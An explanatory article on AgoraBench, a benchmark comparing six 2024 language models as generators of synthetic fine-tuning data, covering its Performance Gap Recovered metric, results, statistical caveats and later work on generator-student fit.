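# AgoraBench: Seungone Kim's comparison of language models as generators of training data

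## What AgoraBench measures and how

AgoraBench is a benchmark, or standardised test, of how well language models write training data for other language models. Seungone Kim, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, built it with nine co-authors from Carnegie Mellon, the South Korean university KAIST, the University of Washington and NEC Laboratories Europe. In *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) had six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta write data for mathematics, coding and general instruction following. They trained a small model on each dataset and measured how much it improved. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the most useful data overall. A model's skill at solving problems did not reliably predict how useful its training data was.

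Kim and colleagues posted the paper in December 2024 and published it in July 2025 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Vienna. On a personal website, Kim names two co-authors, Graham Neubig and Sean Welleck, as doctoral advisers and reports receiving an NEC fellowship in October 2024 for research on synthetic data.

### Synthetic data and the problem of comparing generators

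A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Developers call the result a base model. It can continue a document fluently, but it does not reliably answer questions, because in ordinary text a question may be followed by another question. Developers correct this in a second stage called post-training. The simplest kind is supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect instances, each pairing an instruction with a good response, and adjust the model to make it more likely to give that response to that instruction.

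People can write these pairs by hand, but that is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly have a language model write them. *Synthetic Data in the Era of Large Language Models*, a tutorial by Viswanathan, Yue and colleagues, defines synthetic data as data that people generate with the help of large language models, and gives speed and cost as the reasons for using it. Four of its five authors also worked on AgoraBench. The model that writes the data is the data generator (many papers call it the teacher), and the model that trains on it is the student model.

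Anyone who wants synthetic data has to pick a generator, and the early literature gave little guidance on which to choose. Self-Instruct prompted OpenAI's GPT-3 with a few example instances and had it write new ones. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) used the same method with a newer OpenAI generator and fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on 52,000 instances. WizardLM used ChatGPT to rewrite existing problems into harder ones, and Orca used GPT-4 to add step-by-step explanations to existing answers.

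Each project could show that its own data worked, but the projects used different generators, amounts of data, base models and tests. If a model trained on one project's data beat a model trained on another's, the cause might have been a better generator, a better base model or a larger dataset. Kim, Yue and colleagues, who introduced AgoraBench in *Evaluating Language Models as Data Generators*, ask on the benchmark's website whether an expensive proprietary model is worth its price for generating data, or whether an open model such as Llama 3 would do as well.

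AgoraBench changes the generator and holds the other parts fixed. Kim and colleagues note that *Stronger Models Are Not Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, a paper by Xu, Jiang and others from the previous month, also compared generators, but only on writing responses to existing instructions.

### One run from start to finish

For example, when a generator has to write new programming problems, the run starts from seed data consisting of 874 existing problems with their solutions. Each prompt includes a few of these, drawn at random, as examples. It also includes the meta-prompt, a fixed text that describes the kind of data to write. The generator returns a new problem and a solution, and the process repeats until there are 10,000 new instances.

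The researchers then train a student model on the dataset. The student is always Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from Meta with eight billion adjustable numbers, or parameters. Training goes through the dataset five times and scores the student only on the response half of each instance, so it learns to write solutions rather than problems. Finally, the researchers run the student on two coding tests. To assess a different generator, they repeat the process with the same seed data, meta-prompt, number of instances and training settings.

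Kim and colleagues don't filter the generated data before training, so the student trains on wrong solutions along with right ones. Most people who make synthetic data for practical use would remove duplicates and solutions that fail a check. Kim's team wanted to measure the generator's raw output rather than build the best possible student, and a filter would have hidden some of the differences between generators. The ranking may therefore not carry over to a pipeline with a good filter, where a generator that makes many detectable mistakes would be at less of a disadvantage.

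They also train each student on only one domain. Training on code can improve a model's math, so mixing domains would have made it hard to tell which data produced which gain.

The fixed meta-prompt is another reason for some caution about the rankings. The authors spent more than two hours refining the main prompts by trial and error. Using the same prompt for every generator is fair in one sense, but its wording may suit some models better than others, and a user who tuned the prompt to each generator might get a different ranking.

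### Three ways to write data

AgoraBench covers the three methods into which, according to Kim and colleagues, most ways of generating data fall. The small examples below are invented.

In **instance generation**, the method used in the run above, the generator sees a few complete instances and writes new ones, each with an instruction and a response. Given two school arithmetic problems, it might write, "A baker fills 12 trays with 15 rolls each and sells 140 rolls. How many are left?" It would then add the working, 12 × 15 = 180 and 180 − 140 = 40. The generator has to invent a sensible problem as well as solve it, so it is responsible if the problem is dull or impossible.

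In **response generation**, each generator receives the same instructions and writes only the responses. For example, all six models might receive "Write a Python function that returns the second-largest number in a list", and each would write its own code and explanation. Any difference between the students then comes from the responses. The instructions come from the Magpie dataset. They are plausible user requests that a chat model wrote when given a conversation template with no user message in it.

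In **quality enhancement**, the generator rewrites complete but mediocre instances, changing the instruction, the response or both. For example, given the instruction "reverse a string" and a single line of code as the response, it could change the instruction to "Write a function that reverses each word in a sentence but keeps the words in order" and supply a commented solution. The meta-prompt can specify goals such as making the problem harder or giving it more educational value.

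Three methods in three domains make nine settings.

| Domain | Method | Seed data | Seed size | Tests for the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Instance generation | GSM8K and MATH, training sets | 14,856 | GSM8K, MATH |
| Mathematics | Response generation | Magpie-Reasoning (math) | 10,000 | GSM8K, MATH |
| Mathematics | Quality enhancement | WebInstruct (math) | 10,000 | GSM8K, MATH |
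| Code | Instance generation | MBPP training set and xP3x | 874 | MBPP, HumanEval |
| Code | Response generation | Magpie-Reasoning (code) | 10,000 | MBPP, HumanEval |
| Code | Quality enhancement | CoNaLa | 10,000 | MBPP, HumanEval |
| Instruction following | Instance generation | LIMA | 503 | AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard |
| Instruction following | Response generation | Magpie-Pro | 10,000 | AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard |
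| Instruction following | Quality enhancement | WebInstruct (non-mathematical) | 10,000 | AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard |

GSM8K consists of school word problems and MATH of competition problems. MBPP and HumanEval ask for short Python programs and run them to see whether they work. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard contain open-ended requests with no single right answer, so another language model acts as judge and compares the student's response with a fixed rival's. WebInstruct holds questions and answers from the web, and CoNaLa pairs simple requests from the programming site Stack Overflow with one to three lines of code. (In their own table Kim and colleagues label the last dataset "WebInstruct (code)". This looks like a slip, since their text describes sorting WebInstruct into mathematical questions and everything else.)

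In the instance-generation settings, the seed data serves both as examples for the generator and as training data for the student, alongside the 10,000 generated instances. This changes little in code and instruction following, where the seeds make up about 8% and 5% of the training set. In mathematics there are 14,856 seed instances, so about 60% of the student's training data is human-made and identical for all six generators. These seeds also come from the training sets of the same two benchmarks used for testing. Some of the improvement in mathematics must therefore be due to the seeds, whichever model generated the rest, and sharing them probably makes the six scores closer than they would be with generated data alone.

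### Performance Gap Recovered

A raw test score would say little about the generator, since Llama-3.1-8B can already solve some of the problems before any fine-tuning. The benchmark therefore reports the student's gain as a share of a known gain. Meta has released its own post-trained version of the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and this serves as the reference:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{base}}{\text{reference} - \text{base}} \times 100$$

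Here "student", "base" and "reference" stand for the three models' scores on the same test, and PGR stands for Performance Gap Recovered. Suppose the base model scores 20, the reference 60 and the student 40. Meta's post-training added 40 points and the generated data added 20, so the PGR is 50%. If the student scored 70, it would beat Meta's own version on that test, and the PGR would be 125%. If it scored 14, the training would have made it worse than the base model, and the PGR would be −15%.

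Kim and colleagues note that Meta reportedly used more than ten million examples in its post-training. Comparing that figure with the 10,000 instances behind a PGR of 50% makes the student's training look more efficient than it is, because Meta was preparing a general assistant, whereas each student here is trained and tested in a single domain.

PGR becomes more sensitive to small score changes when the reference is only slightly better than the base. In the invented example, the gap is 40 points, so one extra point for the student adds 2.5 percentage points of PGR. If the reference scored 24 instead of 60, the same extra point would add 25, and the effect of luck in training or testing would grow in the same proportion. If the reference scored below the base, the sign would flip and the PGR would be meaningless. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*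 (2024), which uses a PGR of the same form, leaves the value blank for one pair of models on two of its four datasets for this reason.

Small differences in AgoraBench's instruction-following columns deserve less trust because a small change in score can produce a large change in PGR. The reference model scores 25.5 on Arena-Hard and 24.2 on AlpacaEval 2.0, so one point on either test changes PGR on that test by at least about 4 percentage points. That minimum assumes the base model scores zero, and any higher base score makes the change larger. On GSM8K, where the reference model scores 78.9, the minimum is about 1.3 percentage points.

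The scores in the formula also come from two kinds of test. Kim and colleagues found that the base model could not solve the tasks from the question alone, so they tested it few-shot, with some worked examples in the prompt. They tested the student and the reference zero-shot, without examples. This is a sensible way to get a usable baseline, but it means that part of what the student has to learn from fine-tuning is the form of an answer, which the base model gets from its prompt. A negative PGR shows that the student did worse without examples than the base model did with them, which doesn't necessarily mean that the student lost knowledge in fine-tuning.

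Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI defined "performance gap recovered (PGR)" in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a year before AgoraBench used the same name and form. They wanted to know whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Their PGR is the strong student's score minus the weak supervisor's, divided by the difference between the score of a strong model trained on correct labels and the weak supervisor's score. Kim and colleagues present PGR as their own proposal and call it "a new metric" on their website, and their reference list omits the 2023 paper. Others who use the measure credit Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) does.

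AgoraBench changed both end points of the scale. Zero now means that the student does no better than its own base model, whereas for Burns and colleagues it meant that the student did no better than its teacher. The generator's own score is not part of AgoraBench's formula. Burns and colleagues typically recovered "about half" of the gap on language tasks when a model of roughly GPT-2's ability supervised GPT-4, but because the scales differ, that result is not comparable with a PGR of 50% in AgoraBench.

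### Ninety-nine students, one run each

Kim and colleagues report generating 1.26 million instances and training 99 student models. The breakdown below is reconstructed from the experiments they describe and matches both totals exactly.

| Experiments | Combinations | Students | New instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 6 generators × 9 settings | 54 | 540,000 |
| Alternative meta-prompts | 3 generators × 2 methods × 3 domains × 2 prompts | 36 | 360,000 |
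| Larger datasets | 3 generators × 3 domains | 9 | 360,000 |
| Total | | 99 | 1,260,000 |

The 36 prompt-variant runs repeat instance generation and quality enhancement with GPT-4o-mini and the two smaller Llama models. A co-author wrote one of the two alternative prompts in under ten minutes, and the other asked for output in JSON. The nine larger runs extend instance generation for the same three models from the main comparison's 10,000 instances to 50,000, so each run adds 40,000.

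If this accounting is right, each configuration was trained only once. The authors list a single random seed, 42, and give no error bars. A random seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples, and has nothing to do with seed data. Fine-tuning the same model on the same data with a different random seed usually changes the scores somewhat, and without repeated runs nobody can say by how much here. The count would also mean that no student was trained on the seed data alone, so we can't tell how much of the mathematics result is due to the human-made problems.

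Averages over several settings should be less affected by luck than a single cell in the results. In instruction following, a one-point change in the score on one of the two tests moves that test's PGR by 4 percentage points or more.

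## Which models wrote the most useful data, and whether they were the best problem solvers

GPT-4o wrote the most useful data in five of AgoraBench's nine settings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in three, and GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's smaller and cheaper model, in one. None of the three Llama models, all post-trained "Instruct" versions, came first. The table gives the PGR scores that Kim and colleagues report, as percentages of the gain from Meta's own post-training, with the best score in each row in bold.

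| Method | Domain | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama-3.1-405B | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance generation | Mathematics | **20.6** | 16.1 | 8.9 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 6.5 |
| | Code | **73.6** | 41.9 | 23.4 | 12.6 | 58.7 | 55.7 |
| | Instruction following | **46.1** | 18.0 | 40.1 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| | Average | **46.8** | 25.3 | 24.1 | 10.1 | 24.9 | 22.8 |
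| Response generation | Mathematics | 46.7 | **48.1** | 29.0 | 31.7 | 23.0 | 27.6 |
| | Code | 28.5 | 18.9 | **44.5** | 35.4 | 37.1 | 25.8 |
| | Instruction following | **30.3** | 13.7 | 12.7 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| | Average | **35.2** | 26.9 | 28.8 | 24.0 | 21.5 | 19.4 |
| Quality enhancement | Mathematics | **21.9** | 17.8 | 15.7 | −11.8 | −21.8 | −1.7 |
| | Code | −8.8 | −11.2 | **16.1** | 7.5 | 6.9 | 15.4 |
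| | Instruction following | 7.1 | 9.9 | **21.8** | 3.6 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| | Average | 6.7 | 5.5 | **17.9** | −0.2 | −4.1 | 5.6 |
| All nine settings | Average | **29.5** | 19.2 | 23.6 | 11.3 | 14.1 | 15.9 |

GPT-4o was strongest at inventing new instances, where its average of 46.8% is nearly double the 25.3% of GPT-4o-mini in second place. It was much less impressive at improving instances that already existed, with an average of 6.7% against Claude's 17.9%. (In their running text Kim and colleagues give Claude's quality-enhancement scores as 21.8% in code and 17.9% in instruction following. Their table has 16.1% and 21.8%, and only the table's figures produce the average of 17.9%.)

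GPT-4o's overall lead over Claude comes almost entirely from one setting, writing new programming problems. Over the other eight settings, GPT-4o averages 24.1% and Claude 23.6%, which is effectively a tie given that each score comes from a single training run. On these results, someone who wanted new programming problems had a good reason to choose GPT-4o. For other purposes, the scores for the relevant method and domain are a better guide than the overall average.

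All six models date from 2024 and their developers have since replaced them, so the ranking is now mostly of historical interest. The relationship between solving problems and writing useful data is of more lasting interest.

### Weak solvers that wrote better data

Kim and colleagues also ran the six generators on the tests they used for the students. Claude scored highest at programming, with 92.0% on HumanEval and 89.2% on MBPP, and Llama-8B scored lowest, with 69.5% and 68.5%. But when both models wrote new programming problems with solutions, Llama-8B's data gave a PGR of 55.7% and Claude's only 23.4%. Llama-405B, which was about as good at programming as GPT-4o-mini, had the lowest PGR, 12.6%, while the smaller Llama-70B reached 58.7%.

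GPT-4o was second-best at programming and has the highest score in the same row, so the results don't show that models that are worse at programming write better programming data. The row has no obvious order, and because each score comes from a single run, some may be due to chance.

Llama-8B's PGR was 43.6% with one alternative prompt and 31.4% with the other, and Llama-70B's was 46.8% and 33.5%. All four scores are higher than those of Claude and Llama-405B with the main prompt, so the good results of the two smaller Llama models seem reliable. The poor results of Claude and Llama-405B are each based on one dataset and one student, and nobody has checked them with alternative prompts.

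In quality enhancement, a generator that did harm in one domain could be the best choice in another. When GPT-4o rewrote simple coding instances, the student ended up below the base model, at −8.8%, and GPT-4o-mini's rewriting led to −11.2%. Llama-8B's led to 15.4%, almost level with Claude's. In mathematics, however, the two OpenAI models had the best scores, and all three Llama models had negative ones, down to −21.8% for Llama-70B.

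### Testing the link between solving and generating

Kim and colleagues tested whether these cases reflect a general pattern by comparing each model's PGR with its problem-solving ability, meaning its own average score on the six tests. The table below lists both, along with each model's price in US dollars per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

| Generator | Problem-solving ability | Average PGR | Input price | Output price |
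|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.9 | 29.5% | $2.50 | $10.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.5 | 23.6% | $3.00 | $15.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.4 | 19.2% | $0.15 | $0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 75.0 | 11.3% | $1.79 | $1.79 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.6 | 14.1% | $0.35 | $0.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.2 | 15.9% | $0.055 | $0.055 |

Kim and colleagues used linear regression, which fits a straight line through the points, to test whether problem-solving ability predicts PGR. They ran one regression on the six overall averages and another on all 54 individual scores. R² is the share of the variation in PGR that the line accounts for, from 0 to 1. The p-value is the probability of seeing a relationship at least this strong by chance if none existed, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. In each regression, they report, either R² was below 0.1 or p was above 0.05. They concluded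 that problem-solving ability alone is a poor predictor of how useful a model's data will be.

The results below come from repeating the first regression with the published averages, not from the paper itself. Across the six models, the correlation is about 0.50, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The R² is about 0.25 and the p-value about 0.3, so the relationship is not significant, though the correlation isn't small. With only six points, a correlation has to reach about 0.81 to be significant. Even if the true correlation among models of this kind were 0.7, which most people would call strong, a test on six models would detect it only about one time in three.

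Failing to find a correlation among these six models does not show that there is none. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.5 to 0.9, so better solvers might write worse data, or they might nearly always write better data. Showing that the two abilities are unrelated would require an interval close to zero on both sides, and therefore many more models.

The estimate also depends heavily on which models are in the sample. Without Llama-8B, the correlation over the remaining five rises to about 0.81, still below the roughly 0.88 needed for statistical significance with five points. Without GPT-4o, it falls to about 0.34. Llama-8B could arguably be treated as a special case, since it comes from the same base model as the student and is also the reference model in the PGR formula, which may give it an advantage unrelated to its skill. But choosing which point to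 drop after seeing the results can bias the estimate, and the 0.81 mainly shows that six models are too few to settle the question.

The second regression is less informative than its 54 points suggest, because each generator has only one problem-solving average. That average can only help explain why some generators do better than others overall, and those differences make up about 11% of the variation in the 54 scores. Another 55% comes from the settings, since some produced high scores for nearly every generator and others for none. The remaining third or so is a mixture of generators' strengths in particular settings and luck, which single runs cannot separate. Even a measure that perfectly predicted all six generators' averages would therefore reach an R² of only 0.11, so a value below 0.1 was almost guaranteed however strongly problem-solving ability and data generation are related.

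The link between problem-solving ability and data quality varies by domain. The correlation between a generator's average PGR in a domain and its own score on that domain's two tests is about 0.81 in instruction following, 0.32 in mathematics and −0.41 in code. When the models wrote new instruction-following instances, ranking them by PGR gave exactly the same order as ranking them by overall problem-solving ability, from GPT-4o down to Llama-8B. Each correlation again rests on only six points, and looking at three domains makes it more likely that a pattern will appear by chance. Still, the surprising cases that made the paper well known come largely from code, while in instruction following the better problem solvers tended to write more useful data, as one would expect.

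Kim and colleagues mostly state the finding carefully. In the abstract, they write that generation ability "doesn't necessarily correlate" with problem-solving ability, and the individual cases support that. In the conclusion, they make the stronger claim that problem-solving ability is "not the primary determinant" of data quality, which six models are too few to support.

### Price and volume

A model's price predicted the usefulness of its data no better than its problem-solving skill did. Claude cost 1.2 times as much as GPT-4o for input and 1.5 times as much for output, but had a lower average PGR. Llama-8B had a higher average PGR than Llama-405B at about one thirty-second of the price.

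These comparisons hold the number of instances fixed at 10,000, but a buyer with a fixed budget could generate more with a cheaper model. Kim and colleagues tested this with 50,000-instance runs from the three cheapest models. GPT-4o-mini was about 17 times cheaper than GPT-4o, so 50,000 instances from it cost 3.4 times less than 10,000 from GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini's larger dataset produced the better student in mathematics and instruction following. GPT-4o kept its lead over GPT-4o-mini in code, although Kim and colleagues report that Llama-8B's larger dataset beat GPT-4o's 10,000 instances in that domain.

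GPT-4o-mini's win in instruction following is more striking than its win in mathematics. At equal volume, it had trailed GPT-4o by only 4.5 points in mathematics but by 28 in instruction following, and the extra 40,000 instances closed even the larger gap. More data can evidently make up for each instance being much less useful.

The experiment compares what the models can produce for a given sum. It doesn't show which would be better for someone with plenty of money, because GPT-4o was not also tested with 50,000 instances. The cost comparison also covers only generating the data. Training a student on five times as many instances takes roughly five times as much computing, and for a large student that could easily cost more than the saving on the generator.

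### How much the prompt matters

Kim and colleagues tested three generators with alternative meta-prompts. PGR fell by 3.97 points on average with the quick prompt, which a co-author wrote in under ten minutes, and by 4.45 points with the prompt that asked for JSON, a structured format that programs can read easily. Kim and colleagues link the second drop to research by Tam and others, who found that models solve problems less well when they have to answer in a structured format.

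These shifts are about as large as the differences between neighbouring generators. When the six models are ranked by average PGR, the gaps between them are 5.9, 4.4, 3.3, 1.8 and 2.8 points. In instance generation, Llama-8B with the main prompt (22.8%) did better than Llama-70B with the quick one (19.9%). A user of Llama-70B could have gained more by spending an afternoon improving the prompt than by switching to many of the other models.

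The ranking stayed mostly the same, however, because a worse prompt usually hurt all three generators. In instance generation, GPT-4o-mini stayed ahead of Llama-70B, and Llama-70B ahead of Llama-8B, with every prompt. In quality enhancement, Llama-70B was always last, while the order of GPT-4o-mini and Llama-8B changed with the prompt. The tests did not include GPT-4o, Claude or Llama-405B, so they can't show whether the main prompts favoured any of those models.

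The loss from using JSON was also very uneven. Nearly 90% of it came from writing new programming problems, where each of the three generators lost between 21 and 25 points. Everywhere else the average loss was about 0.6 points, which is negligible. One likely reason is that a program has to be written in JSON as a single string, with its line breaks and quotation marks escaped, and a model can easily get this wrong. These results give little reason to avoid JSON for mathematics or general instructions.

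### Evidence from newer models

On the benchmark's website, Kim and colleagues invited others to submit results and promised updates, but no one appears to have rerun the benchmark on newer models. Other researchers have since compared more recent generators. Their results are relevant to the general question, but they cannot be added to the ranking because the tasks and student models were different.

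*OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest parallel to AgoraBench's response generation. It studies training data for agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer over many steps. Raoof and colleagues gave five models the same mix of tasks, recorded how each worked through them, and trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B on about 10,000 recordings from each. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was the best of the five at the benchmarks, but its data produced the worst student. On 100 software-repair tasks, that student solved 21.7%, compared with 28.0% for GLM-4.7's student and 33.3% for Kimi K2.5's. The differences between the leading generators are small and vary from test to test, but GPT-5.3-Codex came last on all three tests, by margins well outside the error estimated from repeated test runs. Raoof and colleagues did not repeat the training, so the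 weakness of single training runs applies here too.

Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DataPrep-Bench*, used the same student as AgoraBench, Llama-3.1-8B, and asked models to turn textbooks and other long sources into questions and answers. They also trained every student on a general instruction dataset, and the baseline student on that dataset alone. The baseline student averaged 11.7% on seven mathematics tests. Adding data from Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 lowered this to 11.0%, 9.3% and 9.2%. In finance, the same three generators raised the average from 15.1% to between 27% and 31%. With a different student, Qwen2.5-7B, their finance data made the student worse. The amount of data differed between generators, so the order among the three is hard to interpret. But the experiment shows that models much stronger than those of 2024 can still write data that leaves a student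 worse off, as GPT-4o did with code.

Several studies of pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, found that using a bigger generator stops helping beyond some point. In these studies the generator rewrites existing documents, and a new model learns from the rewritten text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compared Llama-3 generators of three sizes. The 8-billion-parameter model did better than the 3-billion one, but the 70-billion model did worse than the 8-billion one when the task was to rewrite web text in a high-quality style. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), moving from a generator with 270 million parameters to one with a billion raised the new model's average score by 2.46 points. Moving from a billion to 12 billion added only 0.21, and the generators with 4 and 27 billion did slightly worse than the one with a billion.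 Very weak generators produced worse data in both studies, so a generator's skill does matter to some extent.

Whether a stronger model writes more useful training data seems to depend on the task. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026), on teaching a model the contents of a set of documents, found that a stronger generator brought no meaningful gain when writing questions and answers but helped when writing new documents. Mistral reported a similar difference in *Ministral 3* (2026), its paper on a family of small models trained to imitate larger ones. During pretraining, the small models learned more from Mistral Small 3.1 than from the much stronger Mistral Medium 3. In post-training, the stage that AgoraBench covers, they benefited from the more capable Mistral Medium 3.1.

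## What makes data useful to the student model

Across the six models in AgoraBench, a generator's own test scores only weakly predicted how useful its data would be. Kim and colleagues therefore looked for predictors in the data itself, using intrinsic metrics, which can be measured without training a student on the data. A reliable metric would save a lot of computation, because scoring a dataset takes much less than training a model on it.

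### Measuring the data directly

Kim and colleagues measured four properties of each dataset.

GPT-4o and Prometheus 2 graded the quality of each response from 1 to 5 against a rubric. Prometheus 2, which Kim and several of the same co-authors also published in 2024, is an open model built to grade other models' output. A third quality score came from a reward model, which reads an instruction and a response and returns a single number rating the response. GPT-4o and Prometheus 2 also graded the difficulty of the instructions from 1 to 5, using a different rubric.

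Perplexity measures how unexpected the responses are to the student's base model. For a response of N tokens it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_t\right)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the base model gives to token t after reading the instruction and the response so far. If the model gave every token a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2.

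To measure diversity, the researchers used an embedding model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then calculated the average similarity between the lists. They did this separately for instructions and responses.

Code instance generation is a good test of these metrics because it produced the paper's most surprising results. GPT-4o assigned the difficulty and quality scores below.

| Generator | PGR | Instruction difficulty | Response quality |
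|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.6% | 3.48 | 3.95 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.7% | 3.45 | 3.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.7% | 3.52 | 2.51 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.9% | 3.42 | 3.96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.4% | 4.03 | 4.03 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 12.6% | 3.50 | 3.74 |

Claude wrote the hardest problems and the best solutions, yet its data produced one of the weakest students. GPT-4o, which also graded the data, scored Claude's solutions higher than its own. Llama-8B's solutions averaged 2.51 on a rubric where 2 describes code with major logic errors and 3 describes code that is mostly correct, so a lot of this code must have been wrong. Training on it still recovered more than half of the gap. Perhaps much of the gain came from learning the form of an answer, which a student can pick up almost as well from flawed code as from correct code, but Kim and colleagues did not test this.

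Neither problem difficulty nor solution quality consistently predicted PGR. Among Claude, Llama-8B and GPT-4o, the models that wrote easier problems had higher PGR. But Llama-405B's data had the lowest PGR of all, even though its problems were about as difficult as GPT-4o's and its solutions were much better than Llama-8B's. Perplexity doesn't explain the differences either, since it ranged only from 1.27 to 1.34.

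Instruction diversity comes closest to matching the PGR order, with GPT-4o at one end (0.464) and Llama-405B at the other (0.541). Kim and colleagues describe this number as a similarity in their text but label it as what looks like a distance in their results, so it is unclear whether more varied problems helped or hurt.

### What the 93.4% figure describes

Since no single metric worked, Kim and colleagues combined nine: three scores for response quality, two for difficulty, two for diversity, the perplexity, and the generator's own problem-solving ability. Many of these overlap, so the researchers used principal component analysis, which replaces the measurements with a few weighted blends called components. The first component captures as much of the variation in the measurements as possible, and each later one captures as much as possible of what is left. For example, if a table lists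 people's height in centimetres, their height in inches and their weight, two components reproduce all three columns.

The first five components captured 39.2%, 30.4%, 11.9%, 7.0% and 4.9% of the variation in the nine measurements, or 93.4% in total, so five numbers can summarise the nine with little loss. Kim and colleagues write in their introduction that these components explain 93.4% of the variance in PGR, but that can't be right, because PGR is not one of the nine measurements. Shuffling the PGR scores at random would not change the figure. The paper's "contributions" of 9% to 12% for each measurement show how heavily the components draw on that measurement, not how much it affects the student.

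A separate regression tests the link with PGR. It has an R² of 0.325, so the five components account for about a third of the variation in students' gains. Any regression with five inputs will fit some noise, and correcting for this lowers the figure to about 25%, assuming the regression covers all 54 datasets. Kim and colleagues report no test on datasets left out of the fitting, so nobody knows how well the formula would predict students' gains from a new generator's data.

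Even 25% probably overstates how much the metrics would help in choosing a generator. More than half of the variation in PGR comes from differences between the nine settings, and the metrics also differ between settings. In response generation, for example, all six generators received the same instructions, so their difficulty scores are identical. Much of the regression's R² could therefore come from differences between settings, which don't help someone who already has a task and needs a generator for it.

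The paper's comparison with problem-solving ability is unfair because each generator has a single problem-solving score, which stays the same across settings. Problem-solving ability is also one of the nine measurements used to compute the components, and it ranks fourth among them by contribution.

### Fit between generator and student

Apart from perplexity, none of these metrics takes the student into account. The same response might suit one student and be too advanced, or too unfamiliar in style, for another. In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) explained their findings mainly by how well the responses suited the student. They had 20 models write responses to general instructions, trained five base models of roughly 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on those responses, and tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2 and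 Arena-Hard.

Within several model families, a larger generator produced a worse student than a smaller one, which Xu and colleagues call the Larger Models' Paradox. Google's Gemma-2-9b was a better generator than Gemma-2-27b for four of the five students. The evidence is weaker for another of their examples, Llama-3.1-70B against Llama-3.1-405B. The smaller model was again better for four students, but the gap was never more than about 0.7 points, and one student's score varied by 0.9 when the researchers retrained it on different samples of the same instructions. The extra size seems to have brought no benefit, but it may not have done any harm. Qwen2.5-72B, however, was one of the two best generators overall, despite being the largest model in its family.

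Xu and colleagues also report that students learn more from generators in their own family. Gemma-2-2B learned more from the responses of its own instruction-tuned version than from those of any larger model. Llama students showed no such advantage. An additional test used Llama-3.1-8B, the student in AgoraBench, and its instruction-tuned version ranked second to last of 11 generators, scoring 14.3 against 31.0 for Qwen2.5-72B. This agrees with AgoraBench, where Llama-8B generated poor instruction-following data. Llama-8B's surprisingly good results there were in code, which Xu and colleagues did not study.

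To predict which generator will suit a student, they propose the Compatibility-Adjusted Reward:

$$\text{CAR} = \frac{r}{1 + \beta L}$$

Here r is the average score that a reward model gives the responses, and L is the average loss of the student's base model on them, which rises as the responses become less expected. β controls how much the loss matters, and Xu and colleagues use 3. If two generators both have a reward of 10 but losses of 0.5 and 1, their CAR values are 4 and 2.5, so the one whose responses are more familiar to the student scores higher.

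CAR predicted the ranking of generators well, with an average rank correlation of 0.889 across the five students, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the reward model alone reached 0.871, so adding fit improved the prediction only slightly. With a smaller reward model, CAR averaged 0.798, slightly below the 0.804 for reward alone. Perplexity under the student's base model reached only 0.43 on its own. These results support response quality as a predictor much more strongly than fit. In AgoraBench's code results, by contrast, the quality scores were of little use.

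### Data made for a particular student

Fit may matter more for individual prompts than for a whole dataset. In *Find Your Optimal Teacher*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this with PerSyn, which chooses a generator separately for each prompt. They collected responses from every candidate generator to 2,500 prompts and scored each response by combining its quality with its "learnability", meaning how probable it is under the student model. They then trained a small model to predict the best generator from the prompt alone, so each remaining prompt needed only one response.

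Across five small students, PerSyn's average scores were 2.7 to 5.6 points higher than those from using the strongest generator for every prompt, and 0.9 to 1.8 points higher than those from the single generator that CAR selected. It sent more than 95% of prompts to smaller generators. Fit helped, but quality was again more important. Scores were highest with a weight of 0.4 on learnability and 0.6 on quality, and leaving out quality lowered them more than leaving out learnability.

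The most dramatic evidence that fit matters comes from *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The student, Qwen3-8B, had already had extensive post-training and writes out long reasoning before it answers. After it was fine-tuned on programming solutions written by OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, its score on the OJBench coding test fell from 18.8% to 8.7%.

They blamed a mismatch in style, and built a method called TESSY to avoid it. The two models take turns within a single response. GPT-OSS-120B writes the parts that solve the problem, and Qwen3-8B writes connecting phrases such as "Okay, let's see" as well as the final answer. Small classifiers determine where each model's turn should end. GPT-OSS-120B still wrote about 78% of the tokens, but training on these mixed responses raised the OJBench score to 25.4%.

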